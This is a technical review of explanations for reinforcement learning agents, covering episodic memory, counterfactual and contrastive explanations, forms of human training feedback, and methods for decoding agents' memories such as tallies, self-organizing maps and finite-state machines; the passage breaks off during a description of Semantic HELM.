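# Memory-Based and Counterfactual Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Agents, and Their Use in Training by Humans

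## Reinforcement learning, human trainers and two kinds of explanation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical score for what just happened rather than being given the right answer. Researchers have trained agents this way to play video games, drive simulated cars and control robots, and companies tune chatbots with a variant in which the score comes from human judgements. People often help train an agent, and others later have to work with it, so both groups have reason to ask why it acted as it did. One kind of explanation points to past experiences that the agent relied on, and another describes what would have made it act differently or get a different result. Whether the second kind also helps people train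 the agent faster is a separate question that is harder to test.

### A grid world with ice

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, use a small grid on which an agent must pick up a key, walk to the lock of the same colour and open it. Some squares are ice, and stepping on one carries a small chance of a large penalty. To put numbers on this, suppose the agent already holds the blue key. The blue lock is three squares to its right, with ice on the first square, and a detour over dry floor (up, along and down again) takes five moves. A red lock is somewhere to the left. Reaching the lock that fits the key earns 10 points. Stepping on the ice carries a one in twenty chance of losing 20 points, and the agent carries on either way.

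The state is the situation the agent acts in, here its position and the key it holds. The actions are the four moves. The reward is the number of points the agent gains or loses after a move. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, and a value is the total future reward the agent expects from a state, or from an action taken in it. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth. By the short route, the lock is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 points, minus an average of 1 point for the ice, or 7.1 points. By the detour it is worth about 6.6, so the best policy is to cross the ice. If the ice were treacherous one time in ten, crossing would be worth only 6.1, and the best policy would be to take the detour.

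The agent starts with none of these figures and has to learn them. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm that Saulières (2026) sets out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the agent corrects its estimate Q(s, a) of the value of action a in state s after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The bracketed term is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the agent's value estimate and the estimate it forms one step later. If the agent values the step onto the ice at 5 points and the best move from there at 9, and it crosses safely, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 5 = 3.1. With α at 0.1, the estimate rises to 5.31. Had the agent slipped, the error would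 have been −16.9 and the estimate would have dropped to 3.31. Over many crossings, these corrections bring the estimate close to 7.1.

### Why the decisions are hard to read

Anyone could print the full table of values for the ice world. Game screens and camera images have far too many possible states for a table, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to approximate the values or the policy. Each weight affects the agent's behaviour in many states, and there is no reason to expect a single weight to represent the danger of ice. Even the table would explain little, because it would show 7.1 and 6.6 but not that the first figure combines the benefit of arriving quickly with the risk of a slip.

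Methods for explaining classifiers partly carry over to agents, since an agent's network also takes an input and returns an output. But someone who asks why a bank's model rejected a loan application can expect an answer in terms of the application. For the agent on the grid, Gajcin and Dusparic give three answers to the question of why it moved right, and all of them involve more than its current square: it picked up the blue key earlier, it is on its way to the blue lock, and it prefers speed to safety. They also point out that a classifier comes with a training set, which shows what a realistic case looks like, whereas an agent generates its own experience and has no natural equivalent. Methods also differ in what they explain, and Saulières's review sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, one sequence of events or a single action.

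### Episodic memory

The psychologist Endel Tulving made "episodic memory" a standard term in 1972. It "receives and stores information about temporally dated episodes or events", in the definition quoted by Hoerl and McCormack (2024) in *The history of episodic memory*. Tulving contrasted it with semantic memory, or general knowledge. In an example from *How do episodic and semantic memory contribute to episodic foresight*, knowing that Canadian winters are cold is semantic memory, while remembering a walk through the snow in Ottawa is episodic. Tulving later increasingly emphasized the experience of remembering, which he described as mental time travel, but Hoerl and McCormack argue that this awareness of oneself in time was part of his idea from the start.

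In reinforcement learning, "episodic memory" has a narrower sense that leaves out the subjective experience of remembering. It means a store of particular past events that the agent can look up, as opposed to knowledge spread over network weights. *A Short Survey on Memory Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ramani, 2019) traces most such work to a proposal called episodic control, in which the agent records any sequence of actions that brings an unusually large reward and repeats those actions whenever it reaches a state in that sequence. *Model-Free Episodic Control* (2016) implemented this idea with a table of the highest return (the discounted sum of subsequent rewards) the agent has ever obtained from each action in each state. For a new state, the agent averages the entries of the most similar recorded states.

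The agent learns fast this way, because one success is enough to change what it does next. On the ice, however, a safe crossing sets the table entry to 8.1, and the entry stays there however often the agent slips, because a crossing with a slip returns only −11.9. Ramani notes that the method assumes a nearly deterministic world and that its figures estimate the best possible return, not the average.

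Boyle and Blomkvist, in *Elements of Episodic Memory*, think that AI researchers use the term "episodic memory" too freely, and prefer "event memory". Their examples include replay buffers, which store past experience for an algorithm to train on. An agent with a replay buffer may store every recent step and still use only its weights to choose actions. A bigger problem for explanation is that many agents store the internal state of their network. An agent can make good use of such a record, but Murphy, Vacaro and colleagues (2020) observe in *A Proposal for Intelligent Agents with Episodic Memory* that nobody can decode it back into the experience that produced it.

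### Fact, foil and difference

A counterfactual explanation states, or shows by example, what would have had to differ for the agent's action or its outcome to differ. Much of the thinking behind it comes from philosophy and psychology through Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of how people explain things to one another. Miller finds that people usually ask why something happened rather than something else they had in mind. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls what happened the "fact" and the alternative that did not happen the "foil".

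The right explanation depends on the foil, the alternative that the question contrasts with what happened. The agent went right rather than left towards the red lock because it holds the blue key. The key doesn't explain why the agent went right rather than up onto the detour, since both of those routes end at the blue lock. The explanation there is that the ice is only slightly dangerous and the detour is slow. As *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) puts it, the explainer must find a cause of the fact that is absent in the counterfactual scenario. Lipton calls this requirement the difference condition. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) writes the explanation as a pair, the value that something had and the value it has in the contrasting case. For right rather than left, the pair is a blue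 key and a red key. Fact and foil must also exclude each other. If the agent went up yesterday and right today, both events happened, and *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) treats a comparison between them as a different type of question.

Miller warns that writers use "counterfactual" both for an imagined outcome and for an imagined absence of the cause. Work on agents has a similar ambiguity, which two terms help to reduce. A counterfactual state is an altered situation in which the agent would choose another action, or in which the action taken would have been right. For example, if the ice were treacherous one time in ten, the agent would go up. A counterfactual action is an action not taken that would have been better, or would have led to a different outcome, in the same situation. For example, the agent slipped, and going up would have spared it the loss of 20 points. That alternative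 is an upward counterfactual, which is better than what happened. A downward counterfactual is worse than what happened, such as a slip imagined after a safe crossing.

Lipton also held that fact and foil need largely similar histories, which is a particular problem for agents. Swapping the blue key for the red one changes a single feature of the state, but to reach that state in the game, the agent would have to go back for the other key, if the rules allowed it. Gajcin and Dusparic count this among the main weaknesses of methods borrowed from classifiers, which can return a state that looks similar to the original but is hard to reach from it in the game.

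A saliency map gives a person less information than this. It is a picture of the current state that highlights the parts with the most influence on the agent's action. Although researchers often make one by blurring a patch of the image and checking how much the agent's decision changes, the viewer sees only where the influence lies. A highlighted ice square would not show how dangerous the ice must be before the agent goes around it.

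A prediction is not an explanation, since a person who has watched twenty crossings can predict the next one well without knowing the reason for it. Miller orders questions by the reasoning they require. Asking what else probably happened requires only association. Asking how something came about, or what would follow if the agent went up now, requires imagining an intervention. A why-question requires the explainer to imagine that something that happened had not, and work out what would have followed.

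### What a trainer can give the agent

Human input comes in many forms. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and grouped the forms by the trainer's intention, which may be to evaluate, to instruct or to describe. On the ice, for a trainer who thinks the crossing too risky, the common ones would look like this:

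| Form of input | What the trainer does | On the ice |
|---|---|---|
| Rating (evaluative feedback) | Scores an action the agent has just taken | "Bad", after the step onto the ice |
| Preference | Picks the better of two stretches of behaviour | Prefers the detour to the crossing |
| Action advice | States which action to take | "Up" |
| Correction | Changes part of what the agent did | Reroutes the path around the ice |
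| Demonstration | Carries out the task | Steers along the whole detour |
| Rule | States a general constraint | "Keep off the ice" |

Preferences are now the usual form of feedback for training language models. Developers collect comparisons between pairs of outputs and fit a reward model to them, a learned function that predicts how good a behaviour is and supplies the reward for training. Metz and colleagues consider this a very limited way to communicate. A plain rating is also limited. If an agent has four possible moves, rating one "bad" leaves three candidates for the right move, whereas naming "up" leaves only one. Counterfactual feedback tries to provide this missing information by pairing a judgement of an action with an alternative action or state that would have earned the opposite judgement. For example, a trainer might say that going right was bad but going up would have been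 good, or that going right would have been good if the floor there had been dry.

The argument for richer feedback is that human trainers have limited time. According to *Model-Free Episodic Control*, deep reinforcement learning systems typically needed tens of millions of interactions, or hundreds of hours of play, to reach human level on Atari video games. A person rating one action per second would need nearly a year of eight-hour days, weekends included, to rate ten million. The Atari figures date from 2016 and agents have since come to need fewer interactions, but no trainer will comment on more than a small part of what an agent does. Trainers also get tired, so Metz and colleagues include exhaustion in the context a system should consider when interpreting feedback.

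### Three directions and four outcomes

An explanation can pass between agent and trainer in three ways. The agent may explain itself to a person who wants to understand it, and need not change as a result. The person may give the agent a counterfactual as feedback, from which the agent learns. Or the agent may show the person a counterfactual so that the person gives better feedback. For example, a trainer sees the agent step onto the ice and is about to rate the move as bad, assuming that the agent has overlooked the danger. A counterfactual on the screen then shows that the agent would go around if the ice were treacherous one time in ten. The trainer now knows that the agent has taken the risk into account, and can reconsider the rating.

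According to Metz and colleagues, interactive machine learning studies how people communicate with agents, and explainable AI studies how agents communicate with people. The loop that joins the two directions belongs to neither field. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) does cover it, and lists counterfactuals among the explanations suited to the phase in which experts give ratings, advice and demonstrations.

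Whether the trainer is a person or a program matters just as much. Many experiments use a simulated trainer, usually an already trained agent, to give feedback in a person's place. Such a program never tires and can always suggest an alternative action. These experiments can show that an agent learns from counterfactual feedback, but not whether people could provide that feedback with reasonable effort. They show even less about counterfactuals that the agent presents to its trainer, because those are supposed to work by changing what a person understands.

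Success can also mean four things. People may like an explanation, which can be measured with a questionnaire. They may predict the agent better, which can be tested by asking what it will do in a state they have not seen. They may give better feedback, with fewer mistaken ratings or more useful advice. Or they may end up with a better agent for the same effort. None of these guarantees the next. Miller remarks that where the aim is to win trust, a convincing explanation may serve better than the true one. A convincing falsehood could score well on a questionnaire while making people's predictions worse. For the learning phase, Retzlaff and colleagues recommend measuring how faithful the explanation is to the model, how relevant users find it and how many milliseconds it takes to produce. An explanation could do well on all three without the agent learning any faster.

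Explanations can improve a trainer's feedback without producing a better agent, because they take time to read. A trainer who needs one second per rating can give 3,600 in an hour. If each rating comes with a counterfactual that takes another ten seconds to study, the trainer can give only 327, and the agent would have to learn eleven times as much from each to make up for the lost ratings.

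## Explanations drawn from an agent's episodic memory

If an agent keeps a record of past events, people can use it to explain the agent's behavior without interpreting the network's weights. The simplest record is a tally. Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew (2019), in *Memory-Based Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, had an agent log its moves on small grids and used the log to calculate how often each move had led to the goal. Blakeman and Mareschal (2022), in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, picked a few situations from a trained agent's memory and listed what the agent did in each. They then gave the list to untrained agents, which learned faster with it, though it is less clear how much of that improvement comes from the explanation.

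### Counting successes

Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, set out the tallying procedure line by line. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the start until the agent reaches the goal or fails. At every step the agent adds its state and its action to a list, and adds one to a running total, T_t, for that combination of state and action. If the episode ends at the goal, the agent goes back through the list and adds one to another total, T_s, for every combination on it. If the episode ends in failure, T_s does not change. The probability of success is the ratio of the two:

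P_s(s, a) = T_s(s, a) / T_t(s, a)

If the agent has moved right from a certain square 40 times, and 30 of those moves belonged to episodes that reached the goal, P_s is 0.75. Cruz (2023), in *Explainable Robotics Systems in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, gives the figures for one square of a three-by-four grid:

| Action | Q-value | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Down | −0.181 | 73.6% |
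| Right | −0.411 | 65.6% |
| Up | −0.998 | 0% |
| Left | −0.998 | 0% |

If a person asks why the agent went down, the answer is that going down has a 73.6% probability of reaching the goal. If the person asks why it did not go left, the answer is that going left has a 0% probability, compared with 73.6% for going down. The second answer compares the action taken with a counterfactual action, the foil, which here is "left". The Q-values for the two actions, −0.181 and −0.998, allow a similar comparison, but they mean nothing to someone who has never trained an agent.

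The 2019 method also has the agent report the number of steps to the goal. In the 2020 paper, Cruz and colleagues estimate that number from the Q-values and not from the log. If the only reward is R, paid at the goal, and γ is the discount factor, then the Q-value n steps away is about R × γⁿ, which gives

n ≈ log_γ ( Q(s, a) / R )

With γ at 0.9 and R at 1, a Q-value of 0.729 gives n = 3. The formula has no solution for negative Q-values like those in the table, so it suits only tasks in which success is rewarded and the steps leading to it carry little penalty. The agent could get the answer more directly from the log of a successful episode, by counting the entries between a move and the end of the list.

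P_s is also flawed because it averages over all of training, including the early attempts, when the agent knew nothing. If an action succeeded in 20 of its first 100 uses and in 95 of the next 100, the agent would report 57.5%, although 95% is a better estimate of the action's current chance of success. Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario*, extended the method to a three-stage task in which a spaceship must escape a cluster of black holes, fetch a shield and reach a wormhole. They computed a probability for each stage and for the whole task. Their exploration parameter was 0.7, which by the usual convention means that the agent moved at random 70% of the time, so the frequencies they collected reflect random movement at least as much as learned behaviour.

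More seriously, the agent chooses actions by their Q-values, not by P_s, and the learning rule doesn't use the tallies. On the three-by-four grid, Q-values and P_s happen to rank the actions in the same order. On the grid with ice, P_s would not distinguish the crossing from the detour. The agent carries on after a slip, so both routes always reach the lock and have a success probability of 100%. The tallies don't capture the actual reason for the agent's choice, which is that the detour is slow and the ice only slightly dangerous.

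Whether this counts as episodic memory is also debatable. As printed, the algorithm empties the list at the start of each episode and keeps only the totals. The agent can report that 30 of 40 attempts succeeded, but it cannot retrieve any of those 30. Cruz and colleagues give a much higher estimate of memory use, which grows with the number and length of episodes. That estimate would be right for an agent that kept every list. They conclude that the method does not suit large or continuous problems such as real robots.

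For those they propose two cheaper substitutes. One is an extra table that the agent learns by temporal-difference updates, with 1 for a completed task in place of the reward and no discounting. The other converts Q-values directly. In a world without randomness it reads

P̂_s ≈ ½ log₁₀ ( Q(s, a) / R ) + 1

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. A Q-value of 0.621 and a final reward of 1 give 0.897. But in such a world the Q-value falls only because the goal is further off, and 0.621 corresponds to a distance of about four and a half steps. The "probability" is really a distance on another scale.

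In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) showed online workers four robot tasks and randomly assigned them explanations that cited either a Q-value or a probability of success. They recruited 228 people and kept the 183 who had not rushed through. The 84 participants who knew least about machine learning rated the usefulness of the probabilities at 7.56 out of 10 and of the Q-values at 1.94. The 22 self-described experts gave 8.36 and 7.33. However, a bare Q-value is a weak baseline, and nobody had to predict what the robot would do next. One explanation gave a probability of 89.7% for a move with a Q-value of 0.621, which is exactly what the conversion formula gives, so a high rating does not show that people understood the number correctly.

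The less expert participants also rated answers to "why not" questions higher (7.88) than "why" answers that cited probabilities (7.25). However, the two kinds of question were about different moves, so the contrastive form of the "why not" answers may not be the reason for the higher rating.

### A network with a second memory

A tally covers every state equally, but someone who wants to know how an agent solves a task does not want a figure for every square. Blakeman and Mareschal start from the finding in Miller's survey that people explain selectively. For example, someone explaining how to bake a cake lists the main steps but not how to crack an egg. To find the main steps in a task, Blakeman and Mareschal use an agent that already has to be selective about what it remembers.

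*A Complementary Learning Systems Approach to Temporal Difference Learning* (Blakeman and Mareschal, 2019) bases that agent on the theory that the neocortex slowly learns general patterns while the hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences. A deep network plays the role of the neocortex, and a self-organizing map plays that of the hippocampus. Each unit in the map stores the coordinates of one state and the estimated value of each action there. When the agent visits a state, the nearest unit shifts a little towards it, and that unit's neighbours on the map may shift too.

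For a grid world of 100 squares the map has only 36 units, so the agent cannot remember everything. The size of each shift depends on how badly the network has misjudged the value:

δ = exp( |temporal-difference error| / τ_δ ) − 1

With the constant τ_δ at 1, an error of 0.1 gives a δ of about 0.11 and an error of 1 gives 1.72, so the larger error moves the nearest unit about sixteen times as far. Over time, the units gather where the network is often wrong. A single visit can move a stored value up to nine tenths of the way to the new estimate. A "memory" in this system is therefore a location that many visits have shaped, with a value that mostly reflects recent ones, rather than a record of one event.

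When the agent evaluates an action, it finds the unit nearest to its current state and computes a weight from the distance d between them. The 2019 paper gives the formula and calls the weight η, while the 2022 paper calls it β:

β = exp( −d² / τ )

Q(s, a) = β × Q_memory(s, a) + (1 − β) × Q_network(s, a)

The temperature τ is 10 in the grid worlds. If the agent is at column 4, row 7, and the nearest memory is at column 3, row 5, then d² = 1 + 4 = 5 and β = exp(−0.5) = 0.61. If a move up has a value of −0.4 in memory and 0.3 from the network, the blended value is 0.61 × (−0.4) + 0.39 × 0.3 = −0.13, so the negative value from memory outweighs the network's positive one. The 2022 paper describes β only in words, as the exponential of the negative distance, and does not mention a square. If the distance is not squared and the temperature is the same, β would be 0.80 in this example.

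This second memory helps the agent perform better. Blakeman and Mareschal compared the agent with a standard deep Q-network, which learns from a buffer of up to 100,000 past steps, on 50 random grid worlds with 30 runs on each. The agent with the map did better on most of them, but its performance dropped considerably when the researchers stopped the errors from moving the units. In a maze where the agent only had to walk straight up, the standard network did better. When hazards were in the way, the agent with the map did better, and its units settled around the hazards, where the rule "go up" fails.

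### From memories to a list

To produce an explanation, the trained agent performs a test run without learning further. At every step it logs the nearest memory, the value stored there, β and the action it takes. The same memory is often nearest for several steps in a row, so the procedure keeps only the step with the highest β for each memory. It also deletes every entry with a β below 0.5, because the network supplied most of the value at those steps. The result is a short list of situations and actions in the order they occurred.

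Suppose a memory lies exactly on a corner of the route, and the agent comes up from two squares below and turns right there. β rises from 0.67 to 0.90 to 1 at the corner, then falls as the agent moves right. A single entry, "at the corner, go right", replaces four or five steps.

The list describes one run, not the whole policy. Blakeman and Mareschal show two lists from the same agent in the mountain car task, where a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb the right-hand hill. The car needed only one push backwards before the final climb when it started near the goal, but the list contained more changes of direction when it started further away.

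Another agent can use the list directly. At each step, it computes β between its current state and every listed memory, and where β exceeds 0.5, it adopts that memory's action and value. If the agent has its own self-organizing map, the listed memories can be added to it before training starts and frozen so that later experience cannot overwrite them.

### What happened when other agents received the list

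In the grid worlds, agents received a reward of 1 at the goal, a penalty of 1 on certain squares and a penalty of 0.05 for each step. On each of two grids, Blakeman and Mareschal trained 12 agents for 1,000 episodes without help. They extracted an explanation from the best of the 12 after 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 episodes, and gave each of the five explanations to a new group of 12 agents.

Agents with the final explanation solved both grids in about 250 episodes. Agents with an earlier explanation also learned quickly at first, but they usually levelled off at a lower reward. As a control, the researchers replaced the pruned list with the same number of memories drawn at random from those the best agent had used on its test run. Agents with these random memories learned slightly more slowly than agents with the pruned list and ended at a slightly lower reward, but they still did far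 better than agents without help.

In the mountain car experiment, 50 agents trained first, and the one with the most reward on the final episode performed 20 test runs. Each of 50 new agents then received one of the 20 resulting lists. On average, the new agents earned more than the first 50, improved sooner and kept their gains, whereas the unaided group's average rose and then declined. The best agent in each group reached about the same level. Random memories helped much less than the pruned list on this task. In a further test, the list also helped agents that ran a standard algorithm without an episodic memory, so a recipient doesn't need the same architecture as the agent that produced the list.

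### How much of the gain comes from the explanation

The researchers gave the list only to agents, so the evidence that people can follow it consists of their own inspection of the plots. They say that the explanations "can be understood and utilized by a naive CTDL agent", where CTDL is their abbreviation for the algorithm. The experiment shows that agents can use the explanations, but not that they understand them, since a recipient just carries out the listed action when it comes close to a listed state. In the mountain car task, recipients earned much more than unaided agents on their first episode, before they could have learned much. In the terms used for human trainers, the list is action advice for a few selected states, together with value estimates. Both giver and recipient are programs, so the experiment belongs to none of the three exchanges between a person and an agent.

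The advice was also unusually good, because it came from the best agent of each group. In the grid task, twelve agents explored for 1,000 episodes each, and the new agents received advice from the most successful one. Even if every recipient needed 750 fewer episodes than the usual 1,000, it would take 16 recipients to make up for the 12,000 used to find the adviser. Blakeman and Mareschal acknowledge this advantage and expect that a list from the worst agent would pass on a poor policy. They did not test advice from the worst agent or an average one, and either comparison would have helped to separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of selecting the best agent. The problem is worse in the mountain car task, where an agent that fails to reach the top early on learns to stand still because every push reduces its reward. Any hint that gets the car up the hill once could prevent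 this, which would raise the group's average without improving its best member, as happened in the results.

The poor final results from early explanations have two possible causes. The researchers compare these explanations to advice from a novice, which can keep a learner from finding something better. The other possible cause is freezing: if the listed entries are fixed in the recipient's memory, the recipient can never correct a bad one. Advice that the recipient could overwrite might have given the same quick start without lasting harm. Freezing might also explain the steadier performance in the mountain car, as the researchers suggest.

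The random control is the most informative part of the study, and its results differ between the tasks. Blakeman and Mareschal suggest, plausibly, that a few random memories can cover a small grid but not a large continuous space. The threshold may also matter. With a temperature of 10, β stays above 0.5 up to a distance of about 2.6 squares. With 36 memories on 100 squares, the nearest one will usually be closer than that, so the threshold would remove few memories, and the pruned and random lists would draw on much the same ones. A difference would also have been hard to detect on the grid because the agents' share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% over the first 200 episodes, so a group that solves the grid after 250 is already close to the fastest possible.

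*A complementary learning systems approach to temporal difference learning* (Blakeman and Mareschal, 2020), the journal version of the 2019 paper, adds the mountain car task and keeps the temperature at 10. Positions in this task range from −1.2 to 0.6 and velocities from −0.07 to 0.07, so even the two most distant states give a β of about 0.7. Either the 2022 experiments used a different temperature, or the threshold of 0.5 deleted nothing and the benefit came from keeping the best-matched action for each memory.

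Neither version of the control tests the central idea that states whose value is hard for a network to estimate are the key decisions of a task. The random memories came from the same map, so they were also states whose value the network had misestimated. A better control would have used ordinary states from the same successful run.

There are good reasons to doubt that hard-to-value states are the same as decisive states. On the grid with ice, a fully trained agent values the step onto the ice at 7.1. The temporal-difference error is +1 if it crosses safely and −19 if it slips. These errors average out to zero but never go away, because slipping is random. If someone walled off the detour, the agent would have no choice left, but the errors on the ice would be as large as before and would continue to attract memories. Conversely, a state can be decisive without being hard to value, such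 as a fork where one branch leads to the goal and the other to a dead end. If the network learns both values early, the errors vanish and the map's units become free to move elsewhere, even though the choice at the fork matters as much as before. The grid worlds in these experiments were deterministic and their hazards lay beside the route, so the squares with surprising values were often also the squares where the agent had to turn. In a task with random rewards, the hard-to-value states and the decisive states would be different.

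A high β also does not mean that the memory influenced the action. If β is 0.9, the memory's values might be 0.5 for "up" and 0.4 for "right", and the network's 0.6 and 0.3. The memory has nine tenths of the weight, but the agent would go up without it too. The link is even weaker in the mountain car task, where one network, the actor, picks the action and another, the critic, estimates the value of the state. Blakeman and Mareschal attach the memory to the critic, so its values guide the actor only during training. On the test run the agent no longer learns, and the actor alone sets how hard to push the car. A large β on that run shows that a memory would have dominated the critic's estimate, which played no part in the choice of action. A direct test would be to delete a memory and see whether the agent acts differently. In the mountain car task, this would require training the agent without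 the memory, because the memory has already influenced the actor.

Even a list that passed this test would cover only part of what people ask for. Blakeman and Mareschal call it a partial explanation and distinguish it from an account of why each decision was right. It contains no foil, so "At the corner, go right" leaves out what would have happened on the way up, whereas the tallies of Cruz and colleagues at least attach a number to the alternative. The list also shows states as the agent receives them. People could read two coordinates on a plot or a camera image with a caption, but not a state of several hundred measurements.

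### Episodic control in 2026

Episodic control was first developed to speed up learning and was only later used for explanation. Besides handling chance events poorly, the original table of highest returns has two limitations that Blakeman and Mareschal point out. It keeps an action's old high score even if the action suddenly becomes harmful, and the agent can't record anything until an episode ends. Their agent avoids both problems by updating stored values at every step.

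*Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls* (Le, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2021) extends this approach by storing the value of whole trajectories, because a table of state-action values is reliable only after the agent has tried every action. To evaluate an action, the agent predicts the trajectory that would follow and looks up similar ones in memory. It stores averages instead of maxima, which makes it more tolerant of noise. It also learns how much weight to give the memory in each situation, whereas earlier systems mostly used a fixed weight. Le and colleagues report faster and better learning than strong rival agents on tasks from mazes to Atari games, including tasks with random outcomes.

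These improvements make the memory harder to use as an explanation, because each entry is a vector from inside a recurrent network, not a state that someone could plot. The network learns to reconstruct past observations from a noisy cue, so the experience is not wholly lost, but a person would need to know what cue to give. The learned weight also can't be used in place of β. Le and colleagues multiply the memory's value by the weight and add the result to the full value from the network, so a weight above 0.5 does not mean that the memory supplied most of the total.

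Some recent work still uses simpler, more transparent memories. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (Kolonin, 2026) describes an agent that learns a graph of transitions between sets of states and records a utility and an evidence count for each transition, similar to the tallies of 2019. On the Atari game Breakout, it performed about as well as some agents based on neural networks. One game is a narrow test, though Breakout is much harder than a three-by-four grid. Kolonin proposes the agent for devices with limited computing power.

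Much of the current work on "episodic memory" concerns agents built on language models, which store experiences across sessions and retrieve them when making decisions. *ReAcTree* (2025) keeps experiences only from successful tasks and retrieves those whose goals resemble the current one. As in the tallies, a failed step can enter the memory because the task succeeded overall. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) lists as open problems where an episode should begin and end, how long to keep it, and how to regulate the influence of recalled episodes on reasoning. Blakeman and Mareschal's agent can log β, which sets that influence on the value estimate at every step, but a language model that reads a retrieved episode as part of its input has no equivalent number to log.

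## Memories that people can read

The memory of Blakeman and Mareschal's agent consists of coordinates and values, which a person can plot. Most agents that need memory instead use a recurrent network, which passes a list of unlabeled numbers from each step to the next. Some researchers try to decode these numbers, and others have the agent store words. A third group shows people a similar episode from the agent's training, without decoding or changing the agent's memory. Each approach gives people something to read, but few studies test whether the agent acts on it.

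### Looking inside a recurrent network

*DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) displays the memory of an agent that performs a task in the video game Doom. The agent has to collect green armour, red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere in that order, and dies if it picks one up out of turn. It sees only what is in front of it, so it has to remember what it has already collected. Its memory is a vector of 128 numbers between −1 and 1, which it updates at every step. The tool draws one row per number and one column per step, with negative values in blue, positive ones in orange and values near zero in grey. An episode can last 525 steps and fill 67,200 cells. Users can sort the rows, for instance by how much they change, and replay what the agent saw at any step.

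Three experts in reinforcement learning each explored the display for about half an hour. One of them had built the agent and helped to design the tool. They mostly looked for rows that change when something happens in the game and then stay the same. One expert found a row that was blue until the green armour came into view and orange from then on, and took it as a record of whether the agent had seen the green armour. But in another episode the same row started out grey. The expert noticed that the first episode had begun with the red armour in view and this one with no armour in view, and now took the row to record whether the agent had seen any armour and also whether it had collected the green one. This interpretation fits every episode the expert looked at, but further episodes could contradict it, as happened with the first interpretation. Jaunet and colleagues accept that the tool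 produces hypotheses and cannot confirm them.

They also ran a small experiment on an easier task, where the agent only collects health packs to survive. They gave the agent a memory of 512 numbers and set the less active half to zero. Over 100 episodes it survived 494 steps on average, compared with 504 for the full memory, and collected about 38 health packs either way. At least on this task, the agent could do without half of what the display shows. This doesn't establish that the bright rows are the important ones, because Jaunet and colleagues report figures only for the full memory and the more active half. If the memory has a lot of spare capacity, the agent might have done just as well with the other half.

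### Reducing the memory to a diagram

A finite-state machine is easier to read than a heat map. It has a fixed set of states, each of which prescribes an action, and arrows that lead from one state to another depending on what the agent observes. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) extracted such machines from trained agents. They ran an agent and recorded its memory and its encoding of the screen at every step. Then they trained small networks to compress each record into a code of −1s, 0s and 1s, and to reconstruct the record from the code. They inserted these networks into the agent, so that everything it remembered or saw passed through a code. Each distinct memory code became a state. A standard algorithm then merged states wherever this left the machine's behaviour unchanged.

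Merging reduced one of their machines for the Atari game Pong from 373 states and 372 different observations to 3 states and 10 observations, and it still got the maximum score of 21. Each observation always led to the same state regardless of the previous state, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the agent plays Pong without using its memory. Their Bowling agent instead ignores the screen and runs through a fixed sequence of moves, which is hard to tell from watching it play.

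The machine does not always copy the agent faithfully, so its diagram can mislead people about how the agent plays. In Breakout, the original agent scored 773, while the machines scored between 377 and 423. After clearing the first board, a player has to press the fire button to continue, and the machines never did. That moment is rare, and the compression networks reproduced it badly.

Merging also makes states harder to interpret, even when the copy is exact. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, looked up which Pong screens lead into a single merged state and found scenes that seem unrelated. The algorithm merges states to preserve behaviour, regardless of what they mean to a person. A reader who labels the state "ball approaching" after seeing one screen will be wrong about the others.

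Danesh and colleagues therefore kept the unmerged machine and collapsed only the stretches where the agent has no choice to make. In Pong this left one decision point, which the agent reaches once per round and where it picks one of three loops. The agent was reacting to a tiny difference in where the ball starts in odd and even rounds, although an attention map highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which looks like sensible play. When the researchers removed all but one of the branches, the score stayed at 21. They compare such a policy to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is an odd or even number.

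After the same pruning, the agents for all seven Atari games tested could play just as well without the screen. One analysis of Pong found memory unnecessary and the other found the screen unnecessary. Both can be right because these versions of the games have no randomness, so the screen and the number of steps played carry much the same information. An agent needs only one of them, and we can't tell from the score which one it uses.

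Randomness makes observations matter more and the diagrams harder to read. For a simulated lunar lander, pruning removed only 11 of 195 decision points and left 1,387 states. Danesh and colleagues could explain individual decisions, such as which engine the lander fires first, but found it difficult to describe the whole machine concisely.

### A memory made of words

Instead of decoding numbers afterwards, Paischer, Adler and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic HELM*, had the agent describe its past in words from the start. They used CLIP, a pair of networks that had learned from captioned images to place pictures and text in the same vector space. The procedure has four steps:

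1. Before training, CLIP converts every word in a vocabulary into a vector s. To suit the environment, the researchers put each word into phrases such as "a screenshot of a …" and average the results.
2. At each step of the game, CLIP converts the image into a vector o. The system picks the k words closest to it by cosine similarity, s · o / (‖s‖ ‖o‖).
3. These words go to a language model, which has already received the words from earlier steps and compresses the whole sequence into one vector.
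4. The agent chooses an action from that vector and from its own view of the current image.

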